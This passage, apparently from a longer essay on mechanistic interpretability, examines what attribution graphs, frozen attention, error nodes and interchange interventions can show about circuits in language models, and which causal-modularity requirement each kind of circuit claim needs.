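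After freezing, the input to each feature is a sum with one term for each incoming arrow. Each term is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, which combines what the source writes, how attention carries it and what the target reads. The feature's activation equals the sum if the sum exceeds the feature's threshold, and is 0 otherwise. An attribution graph shows these terms, usually after researchers have removed the least influential ones.

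The local replacement model meets the equation-level requirement by construction, as any network's full computation graph does. It is harder to determine whether the replacement model's equations also hold in the original network.

### What the frozen values leave out

Suppose an attention head carries information from a source feature S to a target feature T at a later token:

T = A × S

On the prompt, the attention weight A is 0.6 and S is 2, so T receives 1.2. The graph holds A fixed at 0.6, so its equation is T = 0.6 × S, which predicts that doubling S to 4 will give T = 2.4.

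In the original network, S may also affect where the head attends. Suppose, for simplicity, that A = 0.9 − 0.15 × S. Then A is 0.6 when S is 2 and 0.3 when S is 4. With S at 4, T receives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, the same as when S is 2. The graph's equation holds if someone sets S to 4 and holds A at 0.6, but it fails if they set only S.

Ablating S would not reveal the fault, because T receives 0 from S whether A is frozen or allowed to change, but the fault might show up in another arrow. If the head also carries a feature R with an activation of 1, R normally contributes 0.6. Setting S to 0 raises the attention weight to 0.9, so R now contributes 0.9 even though its activation is still 1.

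The graph has no arrow for a feature that influences only where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but omits the role of "Aunt" in directing attention to that name. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options without showing how the model picked that option. The researchers say their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

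Freezing the normalization factors has a similar effect. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the network divides the stream by a measure of its size. If the stream contained only the numbers 3 and 4, dividing by its length, 5, would give 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the 3 increases the length to about 7.2, so the second normalized number falls from 0.8 to about 0.55. With the divisor frozen at 5, that number stays at 0.8.

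The parts of the MLP outputs that the features miss appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 5, of which the features account for 4.2 and the error node supplies the remaining 0.8. If an intervention at an earlier layer raises the true output to 7 and the features' share to 5.5, the gap grows to 1.5, but the local replacement model still adds 0.8 and outputs 6.3. An error node resembles the error term of a structural equation, except that interventions on earlier components can change the gap it represents. The argument from the equation-level requirement to the variable-level one assumed that such interventions leave the error terms unchanged.

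Graphs also normally show only the features that are active on the prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a famous name suppress features for being unable to answer. The graph leaves out the suppressed features because they are inactive, but they may become active when a researcher inhibits the name features. Unit b in the three-unit network was likewise always 0 until someone lowered a.

### Tests in the original network

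The researchers treat a graph as a set of hypotheses, which they test by intervening in the original network. They change a feature's activation, calculate how this would change the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and fix those outputs at the new values. MLP layers after that range can then respond to the change. In *Circuit Tracing*, attention patterns stay at their original values during these experiments.

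Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence that called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, as expected from the graph. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

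*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph primarily explains the substitute model. It grants, however, that the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so the experiment is partly independent of the substitute. The result is good evidence for an intermediate step involving Texas, but weaker evidence for the coefficients on the arrows, since many different values would lead to the same answer.

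An experiment on arithmetic gave a more mixed result. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit while keeping the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

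Some successful predictions are trivial. With attention frozen, fixed weights determine the direct effect of one feature on another, so Ameisen and colleagues describe confirming that effect as "nearly forced". If the graph has a chain from feature A to B to C and they inhibit A, they learn little from a drop in B, but a drop in C is informative. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

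Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, applying each ablation over three layers, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence calculated from the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect ordering. This correlation is substantial, but it doesn't show whether the graph gave the correct sign or size for each effect.

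A stricter test compared how the local replacement model and the original responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, and the normalized mean squared error was about 0.4. As errors accumulated over further layers, the direction of the predicted response became gradually less accurate, and its size could be badly wrong, especially for the larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that the missing normalization causes the errors in size. They conclude that the predictions are reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

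The case studies look more successful than these figures, partly because they test the graph less strictly. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also often had to set activations to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output. A feature's activation is never negative in ordinary use, so these experiments show that the feature can influence the answer, but not that the graph's equation holds for the values the feature normally takes.

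Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published examples as successes, so those examples are not a representative sample. In one failure, on an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

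### Putting attention into the graph

The obvious repair for the example with S and T is to keep T = A × S and give A its own equation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) do something close to this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into attention weights. Each score is a sum of terms, most of them for pairs of features, one at the token receiving information and one at the token supplying it. The researchers list the largest terms and record how much each head contributes to each arrow.

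For the Aunt Sally prompt, they found heads that favour names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. They scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where these features entered the attention scores of selected heads. When they removed the features there, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. A graph with frozen attention would predict no change, because the intervention acts only through attention.

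Another prompt asks the yes-or-no question of whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads carries information from "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. The researchers changed yellow to red in the signal that determines where these heads attend. Attention shifted between the two sets, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

The Aunt Sally experiment also gives some idea of how much freezing can matter. Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads to produce the effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that other heads normally compensate for the change and that freezing prevents this self-repair.

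If a hundred features are active at each of two tokens, explaining one head's attention score between them means considering 10,000 pairs of features. The score alone also doesn't determine the attention weight, because one token's weight can fall when another's score rises. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important cases of this. To track the heads, they replaced the transcoder with features extracted from the residual stream at every layer. As a result, effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an arrow may be valid only very close to the original activations.

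Other groups are working on the same gap. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, present methods to find the signals that cause a head to attend to particular tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among features and measures how much of each score remains unexplained, which helps in judging whether an equation for attention is complete.

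A more radical option is to replace the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) did this for a two-layer model and recovered a circuit for repeating an earlier sequence, the kind of task that the original graphs could not explain. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs with separate attention nodes for a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

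Researchers can also change the network itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections had no effect. On ten graphs, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens were then enough to account for 90 per cent of the influence carried by attention. These simpler graphs describe the retrained network, and showing that the original GPT-2 works in the same way would require separate experiments.

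### How much independent checking there has been

Most work outside Anthropic has measured how well the features fit. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines this score as the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes. The paper compares four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts and finds that its own design scores highest. The score measures how much of the graph is readable, but it is computed from the graph itself, so a high score does not show that the arrows are right.

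Two transcoders can give different arrows for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". A transcoder trained separately for each layer produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. As with the two accounts of the farm, the difference matters when someone intervenes between the first and last steps. According to the first graph, blocking a Copenhagen feature in a middle layer should weaken the later ones, but the second graph has no such feature to block. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer version may misrepresent the original model here.

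*DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. In one test, it replaced all 32 MLPs under study without holding attention fixed or adding error corrections. On ten sample prompts, the composition and object placement survived, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. Nothing forced the original and replacement models to agree, so this test is harder than matching a local replacement model to its own prompt. However, it still compares ordinary outputs, not responses to interventions.

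The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found no standalone audit of whether cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs are faithful to the original network. The best figures on interventions therefore still come from the method's developers, though they have published some that are unfavourable to it.

### A range of invariance or a missing cause

One defense of frozen attention is that an equation meets the equation-level requirement if it holds for some range of interventions. "T = 0.6 × S while attention stays as it was" is a definite claim that a researcher can test by holding the attention patterns fixed in the original network. Freezing also splits a difficult problem into two questions, what the network does given its attention patterns and why it has those patterns. If the interesting part of a computation happens in the MLP layers, as in the case studies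 Ameisen and colleagues chose, answering the first question may tell a researcher most of what they want to know.

The range in the requirement is a range of values for the variable that someone sets, but frozen attention is a condition on a different variable. Haavelmo's driver can reasonably treat a flat road as a background condition, because pressing the throttle does not tilt the road. A feature, however, can change the attention weight that the graph holds fixed. In the invented example, when someone sets S alone, the equation T = 0.6 × S agrees with the network only at S = 2, its original value, and at S = 0, which is too few values to count as a range. The attention weight lies on a path from S to T, and the graph omits that path, just as the circuit model y = a omitted the route through b.

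Both descriptions can be right about the same graph. It may correctly predict what happens when a researcher sets a feature and holds attention fixed, yet omit a cause that matters when attention is free to respond. The effect of this omission will vary from prompt to prompt, and researchers can measure it by running the same intervention with and without attention frozen. The correlation of 0.72 and the similarity of 0.8 come only from frozen runs, so they do not measure how well the graphs predict the network's behaviour in normal operation.

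## Which requirement each kind of circuit claim needs

An attribution graph that is accurate only while attention is frozen supports some claims but not others. The same is true of the earlier cases, so the right requirement depends on the claim. The table compares the cases. For a machine, the weight-level column records whether someone can change how one part responds without changing how another does. A dash means that the description of the case doesn't give enough information to answer.

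| Case | Equation-level | Variable-level | Weight-level | Markov condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle rule alone | Met while road and engine stay the same | Met | – | Met trivially |
| Farm, no arrow from leaves to harvest | Fails | Fails | – | Fails |
| Farm, right arrows but wrong numbers | Fails | Met | – | Met trivially |
| Chemical factory | Met | Met | – | Fails |
| Toaster, if the bolts may come off | Met | Met | – | Met trivially |
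| Carburettor | Met | Met | Fails for the throat | Met trivially |
| Three-unit network, full graph | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Three-unit network, circuit model y = a | Fails | Met | Met | Met |
| GPT-2 name circuit, no arrows to the backup heads | Fails | Fails | Met between heads, fails between positions | – |
| Attribution graph, attention free | Fails | Fails for features that act only through attention | – | – |

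The farm model with the wrong numbers and the circuit model y = a both meet the variable-level requirement but fail the equation-level one. No case shows the reverse, because in a system without loops, a model that meets the equation-level requirement also meets the variable-level one.

### Claims that a component matters

The claim that a head matters for a behaviour requires only one clean intervention. If a researcher patches the head and the answer changes, the head affects the answer. Later heads may respond to the change, but their response is part of the head's effect, so the researcher does not need to know their equations.

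The claim that a head does not matter needs more than one intervention. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact network. They can have the same activation, and ablating either one can have no effect. The difference appears only after researchers ablate the component that the backup replaces.

### Claims that components carry out an algorithm

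"These components carry out this algorithm together" is a much stronger claim, because it specifies which step each component performs and how the steps combine. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), some researchers reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that trace a complete causal pathway from input to output.

A claim that a circuit implements an algorithm needs the equation-level requirement, applied to the circuit model's own equations over a stated range of interventions. Suppose that, in the model, the name movers copy whichever name the S-inhibition heads have not suppressed. The name movers then have to keep doing this when someone sets the S-inhibition heads to new values. If they stop, the model describes a regularity of ordinary runs rather than a step in an algorithm.

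The variable-level requirement is too weak here, because a feedforward network meets much of it automatically. A circuit model with three heads in successive layers, A → B → C, has six ordered pairs of heads to check. In three of them, the researcher sets a later head and looks for a change in an earlier one, which the architecture makes impossible. In the other three, the model has a path from the head the researcher sets to the one they observe, so the requirement allows any result. The model therefore passes without any experiment, whether its equation for B is B = A or B = −5A, and even if it omits a direct route from A to C that exists in the network.

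The requirement can rule something out only when the model has components with no path between them, such as two heads on parallel branches. Even then, it concerns only the distribution of each component's values, so an equation can change without violating it, as happened with the motor's reversing switch.

This argument is an inference from the cases, and none of the works discussed so far defends or denies it in these terms. Hausman and Woodward used the variable-level requirement to argue for the Markov condition, not to judge whether parts carry out an algorithm. The closest support is in Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). On their account, a system implements an algorithm only if each permitted intervention on the system has the result that the algorithm predicts for the corresponding intervention. A model with B = −5A would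 fail this test if the true equation were B = A.

### Claims about editing weights

The claim that editing a weight will change only one function needs the weight-level requirement. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, say that an explanation built from validated circuits should allow targeted editing of a model's computations. This is reasonable for activation edits, since someone with the right equations can set one head at one position and predict the result. It does not follow for weight edits, because researchers validate a circuit at chosen positions on chosen prompts, but a weight edit applies at every position on every prompt.

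Even the weight-level requirement is not enough if "function" means a behaviour. A head might have its own weights and still help with several tasks, so the claim also needs tests on other tasks.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind for neurons. The researchers select the 0.1 per cent of neurons that one task depends on most, then run the model on a second task and give those neurons the values they would have on an altered version of its input. If reasoning is modular in the sense the paper intends, this should damage performance on the second task much more when both tasks belong to the same domain. The test can show which tasks share neurons, but because it replaces activations, it does not show whether a weight edit would be equally selective.

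### How to test a circuit's equations

Suppose a circuit model has an equation for head B, with head A as a parent. The researcher first states which prompts and values of A the equation should cover, and how large an error is acceptable. On each prompt, they then set A, run the network and compare B's activation with the value from the equation.

Researchers should compare the predicted and measured values prompt by prompt as well as on average. Suppose the equation predicts that B will rise by 1 on each of four prompts. B actually rises by 3 on two of them and falls by 1 on the other two. The average change is 1, as predicted, but every prediction is wrong by 2.

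A second check can reveal missing parents. The researcher holds all of B's listed parents fixed and changes something else, and B should not change. In the circuit model y = a, the only parent of y is a. If a researcher holds a at 0 and changes the input from 3 to 5, y also changes from 3 to 5, so the model omits a route from the input to y.

Researchers should also vary components in pairs, because varying them one at a time cannot reveal interactions between them. In the three-unit network with an input of 3, setting either a or b alone to 0 does not change y, but setting both to 0 lowers y from 3 to 0. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, or 3 − 0 − 0 = 3.

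GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and some effects appear only with three or more heads removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* shortens the search by removing a suspected set of heads all at once. It proves that the resulting change in another head's effect is the sum of all the interactions between that head and the removed set, including those that involve several members of the set together. For the three name movers, the method takes only 284 evaluations.

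In GPT-2, removing the three name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The researchers also removed the name movers while keeping the normal outputs of the heads their method had selected. The logit difference fell sharply, which is good evidence that those heads' response to the removal preserves the behaviour.

The method depends on a good guess about what to remove. Sixteen other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, were no better than chance at revealing the backups. Even with the right set, adding the selected heads to the incomplete circuit reduced its measured incompleteness only from 0.47 to 0.24.

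### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, offers a systematic version of this test. In an interchange intervention, the researcher uses the proposed algorithm to predict the result of activation patching. The researcher patches a value from the network's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base), makes the same swap in the algorithm, and compares the two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the answers agree.

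Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network they built by hand. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. If each item is 0 or 1, the network's calculation reduces to

p = |x₁ − x₂|

q = |x₃ − x₄|

y = |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q

and the answer is yes if y is 0 or less. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then compares the two results. On this account p carries the result of the first check, with 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

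A rival algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then compares the two results. It gives the same answer on all 16 inputs, since both algorithms answer yes exactly when the number of 1s is even. Ordinary runs cannot refute the claim that p carries the result of the rival's first comparison.

A swap can distinguish the original algorithm from its rival. In one example, the base is 1, 1, 1, 0, for which the answer is no, and the source is 1, 0, 1, 1. On the source p is 1, so the researcher runs the base with p set to 1. Now p and q are both 1, y is −1.98, and the network answers yes. The original algorithm predicts this, because neither pair counts as a match. The rival predicts no, because x₁ equals x₃ in both inputs, so the swap should make no difference. Over all 256 combinations of base and source, the original algorithm is always right and the rival is right half the time, no better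 than guessing.

Each swap tests the equation-level requirement by setting one variable and checking whether the later equations still hold. Each swap counts separately as a success or a failure, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel. Researchers can also swap two components at once, each from its own source. In the original version of the example, each item is one of three shapes, which gives 81 inputs and 531,441 double swaps, and the hand-built network passes all of them.

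However, like the completeness test, the usual score compares only final answers, so it can miss internal errors that offset each other. Comparing intermediate activations too would reveal these errors. The test also covers only values that the network produces. In the example, p is never 0.5, and the algorithm makes no prediction for that value. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this restriction may be more natural for neural networks. The restriction gives the researcher a definite range of values to test, but a model that passes may still fail under zero ablation.

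*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher also has to supply the algorithm. The test can reject a hypothesis but does not generate a better one. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related test that also starts from a precisely stated hypothesis about how a network produces a behaviour.

### What the swaps have shown in language models

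In a trained network, a variable of the algorithm is usually spread across many neurons, so researchers have to find it before they can swap it. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activations, chosen so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method and concludes that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by base-10 addition. *PLOT* (2026) searches for the variables in a different way but also uses interchange interventions to check the result.

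*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a mapping between a network and an algorithm always exists if it can be complicated enough, and shows that researchers can learn such mappings in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. A high score is then no evidence about the network, because the mapping itself can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. To guard against this, researchers can decide in advance how simple the mapping must be and test it on new inputs. Sun and Toneva add that passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network implements the algorithm.

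Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on language models trained on instructions for handling liquids in beakers. The researchers combined parts of the models' internal encodings of two texts, each describing how a different beaker was emptied. The combined encoding implied that both beakers were empty, which neither text said. The models' continuations from it were consistent with two empty beakers more often than continuations from either text alone, but not always. The result supports a causal model with a variable for each beaker's contents and equations that hold only approximately.

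In a more recent study of the copying task in five Pythia models, Makou and colleagues swapped internal representations between prompts with rare tokens and prompts with common ones, and found them interchangeable. This is evidence that the representations play the same role in both kinds of prompt, even though the automatic search had returned different circuits for the two. The result does not establish the equation for each connection in those circuits.

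### If every real circuit fails somewhere

A critic could object that no real circuit meets the equation-level requirement. Makou and colleagues cite research in which circuits with good average scores still fail on particular inputs, and many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

These failures count against a circuit model only if they fall within the range it claims to cover. A model can also meet the requirement approximately. Geiger and colleagues' measure of how closely a simple model matches a network requires choosing how to measure the difference between two results, how much weight to give each intervention, and which statistic to report. For example, if a circuit model is exactly right for 99 interventions and wrong by 3 for one more, its average error is 0.03 and its maximum error is 3. The average may be enough for a general picture of the computation,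 but someone who plans to disable a dangerous behaviour needs the maximum over the interventions they might use.

When there are too many interventions to try them all, researchers have to sample them, and Asiaee offers statistical methods for doing so. If 300 randomly chosen swaps produce no failures, a researcher can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The sample gives no information about how bad the rare failures are.

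Researchers have to fix the range before the test. Otherwise they could exclude each failure as it appeared, and almost any model would pass.

### If the full computation graph always passes

The demand applies to the circuit model's equations, so it isn't empty even though the full computation graph of any network meets it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the assumption that other mechanisms stay the same under an intervention as a claim about the system. Inside a model, the same principle is just a rule for translating interventions into changes to the equations. For a neural network, the claim about the system is true by construction, but the rule can still give wrong predictions in a smaller model of the network, as it does in the circuit model y = a.

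The full graph also doesn't give people the kind of explanation they want. Geiger and colleagues grant that weights and activations account for everything a network does, but say that explanations at this level are usually not intelligible to people. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* observes that a teacher can walk through the operations one by one, but that this does not answer questions such as whether the model is safe to deploy. A circuit model has to be small enough to understand and still predict the effects of interventions correctly. Meeting both conditions is difficult, so the requirement is not trivial.

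### If explanation does not need modularity

Cartwright would object that a causal explanation can be true of a system whose parts nobody can vary separately. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls modularity foundational to the study of causality because Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions do not work without it. This argument will not persuade Cartwright, who thinks that systems without modularity need other methods.

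Only some explanations need modularity. Someone can explain why training produced a circuit, or which parts of a prompt influenced an answer, without claiming that the circuit's equations hold independently of one another. The claim that several components carry out an algorithm does need modularity, because it assigns a separate step to each component. If setting one component changes the equation for another, the components may still produce the behaviour together, but the algorithm does not correctly describe what each one does.

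Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context. The equation-level requirement is compatible with this view because two decompositions of the same network can both meet it, as do the full graph of the three-unit network and the version that correctly removes b. The requirement excludes only decompositions that give wrong predictions for the interventions they are meant to cover, which also do badly by Williams and colleagues' standard.

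In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as producing causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations. A circuit model that makes predictions only for ordinary runs is hard to falsify as an account of mechanism, because any other model with the same outputs fits those runs equally well.

Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that explaining something by a computation is a way of explaining it causally, but they acknowledge that some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny this. On a non-causal view, a network might count as carrying out an algorithm for reasons that have nothing to do with interventions. The explanation would then not have to meet the equation-level requirement, but anyone who used the explanation to predict the effect of changing a component would still need the requirement to hold.
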